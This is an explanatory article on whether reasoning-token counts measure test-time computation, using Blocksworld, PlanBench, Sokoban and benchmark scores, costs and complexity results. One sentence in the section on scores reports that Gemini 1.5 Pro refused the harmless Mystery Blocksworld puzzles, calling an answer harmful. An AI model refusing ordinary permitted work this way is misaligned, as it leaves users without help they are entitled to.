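# Reasoning Tokens as a Test-Time Compute Budget, Measured on Blocksworld and Other Planning Tasks

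## Blocksworld, PlanBench and reasoning tokens

Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text that a language model writes before it gives its final answer. Developers train reasoning models, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write many of these tokens. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was an early example. Each token takes computation to generate, so people often use the number of reasoning tokens to measure how much computation a model put into a problem, and describe it as a "budget" that a user can raise to get better answers. Test-time compute is the general term for the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

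Researchers can use planning problems to check whether the measure is a good one. A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and the solver has to find a sequence of those actions that reaches the goal. The standard small example is Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle long used in AI research.

### The rules of Blocksworld

Blocksworld has a table, some blocks and one hand, which can hold one block at a time. A block is clear when nothing is on it and the hand isn't holding it. The solver has four actions.

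| Action | What has to be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |

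Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, print a small problem that they gave to o1-preview, the early release of o1. (LRM stands for "large reasoning model".) The blue block sits on the orange block. The orange, red and yellow blocks stand on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have orange on top of blue. The hand can't pick up orange straight away, because orange isn't clear. o1-preview answered with four actions:

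1. Unstack blue from orange. The hand now holds blue, and orange is clear.
2. Put down blue. Blue is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty again.
3. Pick up orange, which is now on the table, clear and within the rules.
4. Stack orange on blue. The goal holds.

The optimal plan length is four, because the hand has to lift blue off orange, release blue, pick up orange and put orange down again. There is more than one optimal plan. At step 2 the hand could put blue on red instead of on the table and still reach the goal, which mentions only orange and blue.

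Lifting a block and setting it down usually count as two actions, but Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts them as a single move. The plan above therefore has four actions by the usual count and two moves by that paper's.

### PDDL, plan checking and search

Planning researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, set out the scheme behind it. A problem has three parts: a domain, which lists the kinds of fact and the actions; an initial state; and a goal. A state is simply the set of facts that hold at a given moment. Each action *a* comes with a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set of facts it makes true, add(*a*), and a set it makes false, del(*a*). The solver may use *a* in state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*,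 and the next state is then

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

If *a* is the action of picking up the orange block, pre(*a*) and del(*a*) both consist of clear(orange), ontable(orange) and handempty, and add(*a*) contains holding(orange). A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the final state contains every goal fact.

A program can therefore check plans mechanically. VAL, a standard plan verifier, goes through the plan once, updating the set of facts after each action, and reports the first action that breaks a rule. It doesn't need a reference plan to compare against, so it can accept any correct plan. In one published example, GPT-4 reached its goal in six actions where the reference plan had four, because it moved a block unnecessarily, and the verifier marked the plan correct. Earlier tests of planning in language models used tasks such as household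 chores, with no agreed statement of the rules. Valmeekam and colleagues complain that human judges in those tests accepted plans that sounded plausible but could not have worked.

Finding a plan usually takes more work than checking one. Classical planners such as Fast Downward and LAMA find plans by search. They generate alternative states or partial plans, compare them, and abandon those that fail. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes Blocksworld in these terms: each arrangement is a state, each legal action leads to a successor state, and a simulator tests for the goal. In the worked problem, the start state has three successors, because the hand can lift the blue, red or yellow block. After two actions, there are seven new arrangements to consider. Researchers call generating a state's successors a node expansion, and they measure search effort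 by the number of expansions. The simplest method, breadth-first search, examines every state reachable in one action, then in two, and so on. It is slow, but the first plan it finds is always optimal.

Optimal plan length is the most common proxy for difficulty, but not a very good one. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) used breadth-first search on tasks in five domains and found optimal lengths from 2 to 63. In one domain, where a robot carries balls between rooms, some of the long plans just repeat a simple pattern. Short Blocksworld plans can be harder to find, because achieving one part of the goal may undo another.

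### PlanBench

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built *PlanBench*, the benchmark that most of this work builds on. They objected that claims about planning in language models rested on common-sense tasks, where nobody could tell planning from the recall of similar text. So they took domains like those in the International Planning Competition, put all the rules in the prompt, and had programs generate the questions and check the answers.

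PlanBench has eight types of test. Two require the model to produce a plan, which must be valid in the first and optimal in the second. GPT-4's six-action plan passes the first test but would fail the second. The other six test whether a model can judge if a given plan works, predict the state after a series of actions, recognise a goal in a different wording, reuse part of an earlier plan, recover after an unexpected change, or extend a pattern from example plans to a new case. The benchmark has about 26,250 prompts, drawn from Blocksworld and from Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane.

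Most of the attention to PlanBench has gone to one small part of it, a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 actions. The Arizona State University group behind PlanBench has kept retesting new models on this set, so scores can be compared across years. But the problems have also been public for years, and Valmeekam and colleagues themselves treat results on a fixed set as an upper bound on a model's ability.

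The benchmark also includes obfuscated problems, which replace the meaningful names with unrelated words or random strings but keep the same logic. The version with unrelated words is called Mystery Blocksworld. Here is the pick-up action, with the facts it involves, under each set of names.

| Blocksworld | Mystery | Randomized |
|---|---|---|
| pick up (action) | Attack | u64y1a9apusmslxb |
| clear | Province | tv30k33pzoulq16w |
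| on the table | Planet | af9tse23ljclsqad |
| hand is empty | Harmony | cql4o62p1yeke3ok |
| holding | Pain | a46zhwykn6jvbabk |

In Mystery Blocksworld, the worked problem becomes a request to make object c "crave" object b, and the solution is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner. Language models before the reasoning models solved almost none of these problems, which suggests that they had been relying on the familiar words. PlanBench already included versions with random strings, but Valmeekam and colleagues generated new ones, shown in the table, for their 2024 tests of o1, in case the existing Mystery vocabulary had entered the training data.

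*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* deliberately keeps meaningful names, on the grounds that obfuscated ones would test symbol handling rather than planning in ordinary language. That is a fair objection where accuracy scores are concerned, but obfuscation is still useful for studying token counts because it changes only the wording and keeps the optimal plan and the number of node expansions fixed. However, a random sixteen-character string takes several tokens to write, while "pick up" takes one or two, so a trace can get longer without containing any extra steps.

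### How a model generates reasoning tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time. The text so far passes through a fixed number of layers, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A reasoning trace is the whole sequence of reasoning tokens for one problem, and the model generates it in the same way. Open models typically mark the start and end of the trace, and the answer follows the end marker.

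*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass has a fixed depth, because information can travel through only as many steps as the model has layers. A longer prompt makes the computation wider but doesn't add steps. Writing a token and feeding it back in makes the computation deeper, so *T* tokens allow *T* passes in sequence. A model with 40 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can in principle carry one line of dependent steps through 40,000 layers.

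Only in principle, because the tokens have to carry something. He and colleagues prove that if one swaps a model's trace for text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, accuracy can be no better than the best that a computation of fixed depth can achieve. They tested this on a task where the model has to combine a long series of rearrangements into one, choosing among 60 possible answers. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each step solved every length tried, from 8 items to 128. With the trace erased they fell to chance. An earlier paper, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), had found that rows of dots do help on some problems, namely those that break into parts a model can work on side by side. The two results fit together. Meaningless tokens give a model extra room to compute in parallel, while a long chain of steps, each needing the last, requires tokens that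 record where things stand. In Blocksworld that might mean writing out the arrangement after every action. (The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it says nothing direct about a set of problems with at most five blocks.)

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) prints some of the text Google's Gemini produced on a larger problem, where the goal was to put block b3 on block b16. The text begins by tracing the stack above b3, then lists seven blocks to clear away, then gives a plan for reaching b3. It is only a summary, because Google's public interface doesn't release the full trace. Anthropic hides the reasoning text altogether by default on Claude 5 and later models.

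### Cap, spend and price

Papers and product pages use the word "budget" for three different quantities.

The token cap is the most tokens a model may generate on a problem. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Steering thinking* describes its cap as a hard limit on reasoning and answer combined. The token spend is the number of tokens the model actually generates, which may be far below the cap. OpenAI's developer guide gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. The price to the user is the token spend times a rate per token, plus a charge for the prompt. Both companies charge for reasoning tokens at the output rate, whether or not the user can read them. In Anthropic's sample bill, 312 of the 348 output tokens were reasoning.

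Raising the token cap does not necessarily change how many reasoning tokens a model uses. If a model was stopping at a tenth of the cap, doubling the cap changes nothing, and a flat accuracy curve from such an experiment doesn't show what more reasoning would do. Most commercial models also lack an exact control for the number of reasoning tokens used. Developers get an "effort" setting, which Anthropic calls soft guidance. Older Claude models also accept a token budget for reasoning, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that this is a target, that the model may stop well short of it, and that models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject the setting.

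A low cap can stop a model before it answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with reasoning switched on and a cap of 256 tokens. The model spent all 256 on reasoning, never reached an answer, and scored 8.4%. In a separate series on the same test, raising the cap from 256 to 512 tokens increased accuracy from 51.55% to 92.04%, with the same model and questions. Planning scores from runs that hit their cap have the same problem, because a missing plan may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. OpenAI suggests leaving at least 25,000 tokens free to begin with, and warns that a user can otherwise pay for reasoning and get no answer.

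Comparing token counts is reasonably safe within one model but gives a rough guide at best across models. Each model splits text into tokens in its own way, and a large model requires far more arithmetic per token than a small one.

### Why researchers use planning tasks

Most claims about test-time compute come from mathematics and coding tests, which have a contamination problem. Shojaee and colleagues point to the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones, while the models did worse, which may mean that the 2024 questions were in the models' training data. The difficulty of such questions is also a matter of opinion, and researchers cannot raise it in small, controlled steps.

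Researchers can make Blocksworld problems harder by adding blocks. The rules fit in the prompt, a verifier can check every answer, and new problems are easy to generate. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) generated 9,132 problems with 3 to 12 blocks and plans of 3 to 39 actions, and used a classical planner to solve each one. The planner is perhaps the most useful part of this setup, because researchers can compare the number of node expansions a known algorithm needs for a problem with the number of tokens a model uses. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) made this comparison for small models on mazes and found only a loose correlation.

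A model can still use a memorised method on fresh problems, even though it can't have memorised their answers. Blocksworld is in many textbooks, and the Gemini summary above refers to stacks although the prompt listed only unordered facts about which block was on which. The paper attributes this to the model already knowing the puzzle, and therefore restates the problem in a form that looks less like Blocksworld.

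### Comparing alternatives or repeating them

Suppose two models each write 600 reasoning tokens on the worked problem and then give the same correct plan. In the first trace, the model considers lifting blue, red or yellow, drops red and yellow because neither frees the orange block, weighs putting blue on the table against putting it on red, and checks the result. In the second, the model notes that orange isn't clear because blue is on it, repeats this many times in much the same words, then breaks off and lists four actions. Both traces cost the same at the same rates, and their token counts don't show that only the first contains search. The main question in what follows is whether extra reasoning tokens on planning problems are mostly like those in the first trace or the second.

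Traces of the second kind do occur. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if it contains the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. On AIME problems, with the most likely token chosen at every step, a small model named OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model that had generated its training examples. One trace got stuck repeating a single statement about word pairs. Another repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. This second pattern superficially resembles search. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) treats it as faulty search, in which the model returns to a line of reasoning it has already ruled out, and found it in 38% to 83% of the failed AIME traces it sampled from two small models, depending on the model and the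 sampling method.

A program can easily detect exact repetition in a trace, but reworded repetition is much harder to detect because one has to know what each step establishes. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) uses one language model to label every step of another's trace (deriving a result, assuming something, checking, rejecting and so on), and a program then arranges the steps as a tree. A new alternative opens a branch, while a reworded old result is placed where it first appeared. Human reviewers agreed with only 64% of the repetitions this method flagged, compared with 49% for a rule based on recurring phrases. Qwen3-8B evidently can write out competing options, since its tree for a number puzzle fanned out into alternatives, but its trees for PlanBench problems were chains of plan steps that rarely branched.

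That is one small model, and a chain without branches doesn't prove that tokens were wasted. Putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up solves any solvable Blocksworld problem without comparing alternatives, so a trace of this procedure grows with the number of blocks but contains no search. The dots experiment also shows that a model can compute something useful while writing meaningless text, so an uninformative trace doesn't establish what the model computed internally.

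## How much computation Blocksworld requires

A token count is hard to interpret without some idea of how many tokens the problem requires. Blocksworld is simple enough to work this out, and the number depends heavily on whether the solver must find the shortest plan or any valid one.

### Finding any valid plan

The table-first procedure puts every block on the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. With *n* blocks, at least one already stands on the table at the start, so the solver has to take down at most *n* − 1 blocks, using two actions for each (unstack, put down). At least one block also ends on the table, so the solver has to place at most *n* − 1 blocks, again with two actions each (pick up, stack). The whole plan therefore has at most

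2(*n* − 1) + 2(*n* − 1) = 4(*n* − 1)

actions, or 16 for five blocks. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, give a slightly looser bound of 2*n* moves, where a move carries a block from one place to another and so equals two actions here. They also show that a program can produce the plan in time proportional to the size of the problem.

Some five-block problems need 16 actions. One example starts with a tower that reads a, b, c, d, e from top to bottom, and the goal is the same tower with c and d swapped. Block e stays put, but c can't go onto e until all four blocks above e have come off. None of the four can go straight to its final place, so each moves twice, for a total of 16 actions. The longest problems in PlanBench's fixed set also need 16 actions, so a solver that never considers an alternative still finds a shortest plan for them.

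The procedure also never has to backtrack. In Blocksworld a solver can always reverse its last action, for example by unstacking a block it has just stacked, so a poor choice adds a few actions to the plan but never makes the goal unreachable.

### Finding the shortest plan

On many problems the table-first plan is longer than necessary. Suppose block a sits on b and c sits on d, and the goal is to have a on d and c on b. The table-first plan takes eight actions, but putting a on the table, moving c straight onto b, and then moving a onto d takes only six. At least one block has to go to the table first because a and c are in each other's way, which Gupta and Nau call a deadlock.

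They describe a greedy method that moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can, and otherwise moves one to the table. If *m* is the number of blocks and *q* the number already in their final positions, every plan needs at least *m* − *q* moves, and the greedy plan needs at most 2(*m* − *q*). It is therefore never more than twice as long as the best plan. The optimal length is

*m* − *q* + *r* moves,

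where *r* is the smallest number of detours that breaks every deadlock. In the example above, *m* is 4, *q* is 2 and *r* is 1, which gives three moves, or six actions.

Finding *r* is the hard part. A single detour can break several deadlocks at once, so the solver has to find the smallest set of blocks whose detours break every deadlock. Gupta and Nau prove that this is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Their proof takes a known hard problem, finding the fewest links to remove from a network of one-way links so that no loops remain, and translates it into Blocksworld. A method that always found shortest Blocksworld plans quickly would therefore solve that problem quickly too.

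The difficulty comes from deadlocks that several blocks share, because a deadlock formed by a single block involves no choice. In the five-block tower above, each of the four upper blocks forms a deadlock by itself, because it stands above e both at the start and in the goal but isn't in its final position. It therefore has to move twice in any plan. About 40% of blocks in random problems are like this, according to a summary of *Blocks World Revisited* (Slaney and Thiébaux, 2001).

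NP-hardness describes how the work grows with problem size, so it is a poor guide to the work needed for problems of the size in these benchmarks. Slaney and Thiébaux's web page *Blocks World*, which offers their software, describes a program that finds optimal plans and "copes pretty well with up to about 150 blocks." Near-optimal plans are even easier to find. Their paper *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* reports programs that handled ten thousand blocks in a second, with plans typically well under twice the optimal length.

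The computation required therefore depends on which version of the task a benchmark sets. PlanBench's main test accepts any valid plan. Apple's Blocksworld prompt asks for the shortest sequence, but its checker accepts any correct one, as *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) points out. A model that follows the prompt might therefore spend tokens on a harder problem than the one Apple scores. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) asks for an optimal plan and checks for one. It also adds constraints, which may forbid putting certain blocks on the table. When they do, the table-first procedure no longer works without changes. Gupta and Nau had earlier considered a related change, in which the table has limited room and the blocks differ in size. Some shortest plans then become exponentially long.

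### How many states there are

There are *n*! ways to line up *n* blocks, and cutting the line at *k* − 1 of its *n* − 1 gaps makes *k* towers. The number of arrangements is *n*! times the number of ways to choose the cuts, divided by *k*! because the order of the towers on the table doesn't matter. Five blocks can form one tower in 120 ways, two towers in 240, three in 120, four in 20 and five in one. That makes 501 arrangements with an empty hand. *Number of "sets of lists"*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of integer sequences OEIS, gives the same figure. The hand can also hold one of the five blocks while the other four stand in any of 73 arrangements, which adds 5 × 73 = 365 states, for a total of 866.

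The token estimates here assume that a trace carrying out the table-first procedure writes out every action and restates the arrangement after each one. Lawsen used OpenAI's tokenizer to estimate about 10 tokens per move in the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, and a Blocksworld action is of similar length. Describing an arrangement is assumed to take eight tokens per block. These estimates are rough, and a terse notation could cut them several-fold.

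| Blocks | States | Table-first actions, at most | Tokens to write every state | Tokens to carry out the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 8 | 530 | 270 |
| 4 | 125 | 12 | 4,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 866 | 16 | 35,000 | 800 |
| 6 | 7,057 | 20 | 340,000 | 1,200 |
| 8 | 695,417 | 28 | 45 million | 2,100 |
| 12 | 22 billion | 44 | 2 trillion | 4,700 |
| 20 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 76 | 10²³ | 13,000 |

With three blocks, the two columns of tokens differ only by a factor of two, so the length of a trace is almost no evidence of its method. With five, writing out every state would take about 35,000 tokens, which is a lot but within the range that reasoning models generate. With six or more, exhaustive written search is impractical. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) also tested o1 on 110 harder problems with 6 to 20 blocks, and a model that searches on those has to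 be highly selective about which states it writes down.

A model that uses 10,000 tokens on a five-block problem uses about twelve times as many as the procedure needs, even when the procedure restates the full state after every action. The extra tokens could be search, checking or repetition.

### What token counts should look like

Three plausible accounts of what determines token use predict different patterns. If a model searches, its token use should track the number of node expansions. If it carries out a procedure it already knows, token use should track the length of the plan the procedure produces. If trace length is mostly a stylistic habit picked up in training, token use should track neither, and might stay flat as problems get harder or change with the wording of the prompt.

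Plan length and node expansions usually rise together. With five blocks, breadth-first search finds a two-action plan after a handful of expansions, but must go through most of the 866 states to find a 16-action plan. Adding blocks tends to lengthen plans and always multiplies the states. A benchmark that varies either plan length or the number of blocks will therefore show a correlation between tokens and plan length, whether the model is searching or following a procedure.

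The curve of token use against plan length gives some evidence of whether a model is searching or following a procedure. The computation a procedure needs grows in step with the plan, while the computation for breadth-first search multiplies with each extra action until there are no new states to explore. But better guidance reduces unnecessary expansions, and a search whose guidance is always right expands only the states along the plan. Such a search takes as much computation as following a procedure and, in a sense, is the same thing. A token cap can also flatten a steep curve.

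It would be more informative to choose problems where the two quantities come apart:

| Problem | Shortest plan | Breadth-first expansions, at most | Table-first actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, all on the table; put a on b and c on d | 4 | 41 | 4 |
| 20 blocks, all on the table; put a on b and c on d | 4 | 7,241 | 4 |
| 12 blocks in two towers of six; move the top block of one onto the other | 2 | 3 | 40 |

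The first two problems have the same four-action solution. With *n* blocks on the table there are *n* states after one action, *n*(*n* − 1) new ones after two, and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) after three. Breadth-first search may have to expand all of them, plus the start, before it reaches the goal. The sixteen extra blocks therefore multiply its work by more than 170, whereas the table-first procedure ignores them. (A trace that keeps restating the whole arrangement would still get longer, but only about in proportion to the number of blocks.)

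In the last problem, search has the advantage instead. Only two blocks are clear at the start, so search finds the answer almost at once. The table-first procedure, followed strictly, takes ten blocks down and puts ten back up, for 40 actions. Optimal plan length can therefore be the wrong measure even for a model that carries out a procedure, because the model's token use should follow the length of the plan it actually writes.

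These predictions concern how spend changes from problem to problem within one model.

### Why written steps can add power

Each written token gives a transformer another pass of fixed depth, and complexity theory describes what the extra passes let it compute. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes problems that many processors can speed up from "inherently serial" ones, where each step needs the result of the one before. In its Sudoku example, a solver can fill many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others. Formally, a problem is parallel if a circuit can solve it with a width that grows as a fixed power of the input size and a depth that grows only as a power of its logarithm. A single transformer pass is weaker still, because its depth doesn't grow with the input.

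Written steps remove the limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that they let a transformer solve inherently serial problems, assuming some well-known conjectures in complexity theory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the number of written steps to ordinary computation. Write TIME(*t*) for the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t* steps, and CoT(*t*) for those that some transformer can solve with *t* written tokens. For an input of length *n*, leaving out logarithmic factors,

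TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²).

With *t* reasoning tokens, a transformer can reproduce *t* steps of a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's computation in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input. How much the tokens help depends on how *t* grows with *n*. If *t* grows only logarithmically, the tokens add little. If it grows linearly, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. If it grows as a fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time.

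Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that even a modest increase in the number of steps makes new problems solvable. For any reasonable *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*, and any ε > 0, the class of problems solvable in *r*(*n*) steps, CoT(*r*(*n*)), is strictly smaller than CoT(*r*(*n*)^(1+ε)). The earlier simulations guaranteed new solvable problems only when the number of steps rose from *t* to *t*⁹. Le and colleagues sharpen this result by padding inputs with meaningless symbols, so that the same number of steps becomes small relative to the longer input. Their theorem guarantees that some problem benefits from each increase, but it doesn't establish that Blocksworld is one.

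In theory, the number of reasoning tokens could matter a great deal for finding shortest plans. With polynomially many tokens, a model can solve exactly the problems in P, and finding shortest Blocksworld plans is NP-hard. So unless P equals NP, no token budget that grows as a fixed power of the number of blocks will be enough for every problem.

Tracking the blocks through a valid plan requires little serial computation. Under PDDL's rules, whether a fact holds at some point depends only on the last earlier action that added or deleted it, or on the initial state if none did. A solver can look this up for every fact at once, although a verifier such as VAL steps through the plan one action at a time. But in the task that He and colleagues used, each rearrangement acts on the order the earlier ones left behind, so no such lookup is available.

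The next action in the table-first procedure is also easy to find. The solver looks for a clear block that started on another block and hasn't yet moved. When none are left, it looks for a block whose support in the goal is already in place. Both choices take a fixed number of lookups in the problem and the plan so far. Each action a transformer writes becomes input for choosing the next, so in principle one with suitable weights could write a valid plan without any reasoning tokens.

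### From a proof to a trained model

The qualification "with suitable weights" also applies to the theorems about what reasoning tokens add. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that the right weights exist by constructing them. Their transformers use a slightly modified form of normalisation and an idealised form of attention, which gives equal weight to every position it selects and none to the rest. According to an overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), such proofs typically have a transformer simulate a machine, with the generated tokens recording the machine's state and the contents of its tape. Training doesn't start from that construction, and none of these theorems shows that it arrives there. The proofs establish that 30,000 tokens leave room for 30,000 dependent steps, but a trained model might write that many tokens without simulating such a machine, and might take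 far fewer steps.

The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit. Five blocks have only 501 arrangements with an empty hand, which gives about 251,000 pairs of a start and a fully specified goal. A large model could in principle memorise an answer for each pair. Liu and colleagues similarly concede that, under their own hypothesis, a problem may be serial in the worst case while a parallel method solves most instances in practice.

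### Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Sokoban has no equivalent of the Blocksworld table, so a wrong move can make a level unsolvable, whereas in Blocksworld it only lengthens the plan.

Valmeekam and colleagues note that deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time in Blocksworld and Logistics but is PSPACE-complete in Sokoban, citing a 1997 proof by Joseph Culberson. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Finding any solution to a Sokoban level is therefore at least as hard as finding a shortest Blocksworld plan, and most theorists believe it is harder. Some solvable levels may have no short solution. If every solvable level had a solution of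 polynomial length, a program could check that solution quickly, so Sokoban would be in NP and NP would equal PSPACE, which few theorists expect.

Liu and colleagues add that for problems beyond P, the total amount of computation matters more than whether it is serial. This limits longer traces too, since each token adds only one more forward pass.

Sokoban's complexity classification describes how difficulty grows with size, so, as with Blocksworld, small instances aren't necessarily hard. Valmeekam and colleagues generated 55 Sokoban levels, on grids from 4×4 to 10×10 with one to four boxes. A 4×4 grid with an agent and one box has at most 240 positions, fewer than Blocksworld has with five blocks, while a 10×10 grid with four boxes has up to 376 million. On the larger levels, a model can't write out every position and has no general procedure like table-first to fall back on. It has to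 identify safe pushes by looking ahead or using patterns it learned in training.

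## Scores, time and cost on planning tests

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024, and Valmeekam and colleagues ran both on PlanBench within about a week. The best of ten ordinary language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6% of the benchmark's 600 fixed Blocksworld problems, and none had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. (Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery questions on the grounds that a response would be harmful.) o1-preview solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones.

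*A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, added DeepSeek R1, an openly released reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The accuracy figures below come from the leaderboard in the group's code repository, *LLMs and Planning*. The prompts contained no worked example.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery | Random names | 110 longer problems | Price per 100 problems |
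|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | – | – | $0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – | – | – |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 10% | $3.69 |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% | 23.6% | $42.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.1% | 43.3% | 25.8% | 53.6% | $2.07 |

R1's price comes from *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025), which reports slightly lower scores for R1, 97% and 42.6%.

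o1-mini did worse than Llama on ordinary Blocksworld but far better on the disguised version, so a model can do fairly well on the ordinary problems without being able to handle the same logic under other names. GPT-4 had shown the same weakness. When the researchers told it how to translate the Mystery words back into Blocksworld terms, it still solved only 10%, compared with about 35% of the problems in their original wording.

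The 110 longer problems have optimal plans of 20 to 40 actions, and most of the ones o1-preview solved need fewer than 28. Any valid plan counted, so the table-first procedure would have solved all 110. The failures therefore don't show that the problems required more search than the model could do. o1-preview may have made mistakes in carrying out a simple method, or used a worse one. It also seems to have had a limit on its reasoning tokens, which Valmeekam and colleagues suspect lowered its scores.

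Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested other domains in *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models*. They found that o1-preview obeyed constraints better than GPT-4, but its plans contained redundant actions and it generalised poorly on spatial problems.

### Problems with no solution

Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 of the Blocksworld problems unsolvable by adding a requirement that contradicted the rest of the goal. In the earlier blue-and-orange problem, for example, the goal could require blue on orange as well as orange on blue. o1-preview correctly called 27 of the 100 impossible. For 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the other 54 it wrote out a full plan that could not work. With random names it recognised only 16%, and it wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Earlier models had almost never called any problem impossible.

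These are poor results for a task that requires no search. Any Blocksworld arrangement can be reached from any other, so a problem is unsolvable only if its goal contradicts itself, which a solver can check from the goal alone. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* reports an even lower rate, under 10%, for ten unsolvable tasks in five domains. Its four models include small ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the figure is weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

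### Time and price

Fast Downward solved all 600 problems under every set of names, in an average of 0.265 seconds each on a personal computer. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on Blocksworld, 83 on Mystery and 111 with random names, between 150 and 420 times as long. The o1 experiments cost the researchers $1,897.55 in less than a week.

o1-preview's price per problem was 65 times GPT-4o's. Price per correct plan is perhaps a more useful comparison. If the average prices in the table hold for ordinary Blocksworld, a correct plan cost about 43 cents from o1-preview, and about 2 cents from either GPT-4o or R1. R1 therefore matched o1-preview's accuracy on these problems at a twentieth of the price. Companies set their own rates per token, so a gap of this size needn't reflect a similar gap in tokens or in computation.

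The cost of a single problem can also differ a good deal from the average. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study, found that token use can vary widely when the same model gets the same question repeatedly, even if it answers correctly every time. A user therefore can't know in advance what a given problem will cost. According to the journal version of the o1 study, accuracy alone is misleading for this reason, and other ways of spending the same money on test-time compute can do just as well.

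### Larger problems and newer models

Problems with five blocks no longer separate the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised 2026) uses much larger ones. It tests models on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, and the longest plan the classical planner LAMA found for them has 1,194 actions.

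Each language model received the domain and the task in PDDL, a sample task and plan from each of two other domains, and a checklist of common pitfalls. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the plan. The classical planners were LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, the latter two of which had each won a track of the competition. They had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. The researchers then repeated the test with all names replaced by random strings, which makes no difference to the planners.

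| Solver | All 360 tasks | All 360, random names | Blocksworld (45) | Blocksworld, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 26 | 26 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
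| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, but three fewer when the names were random. Two years earlier, language models were failing on problems with five blocks.

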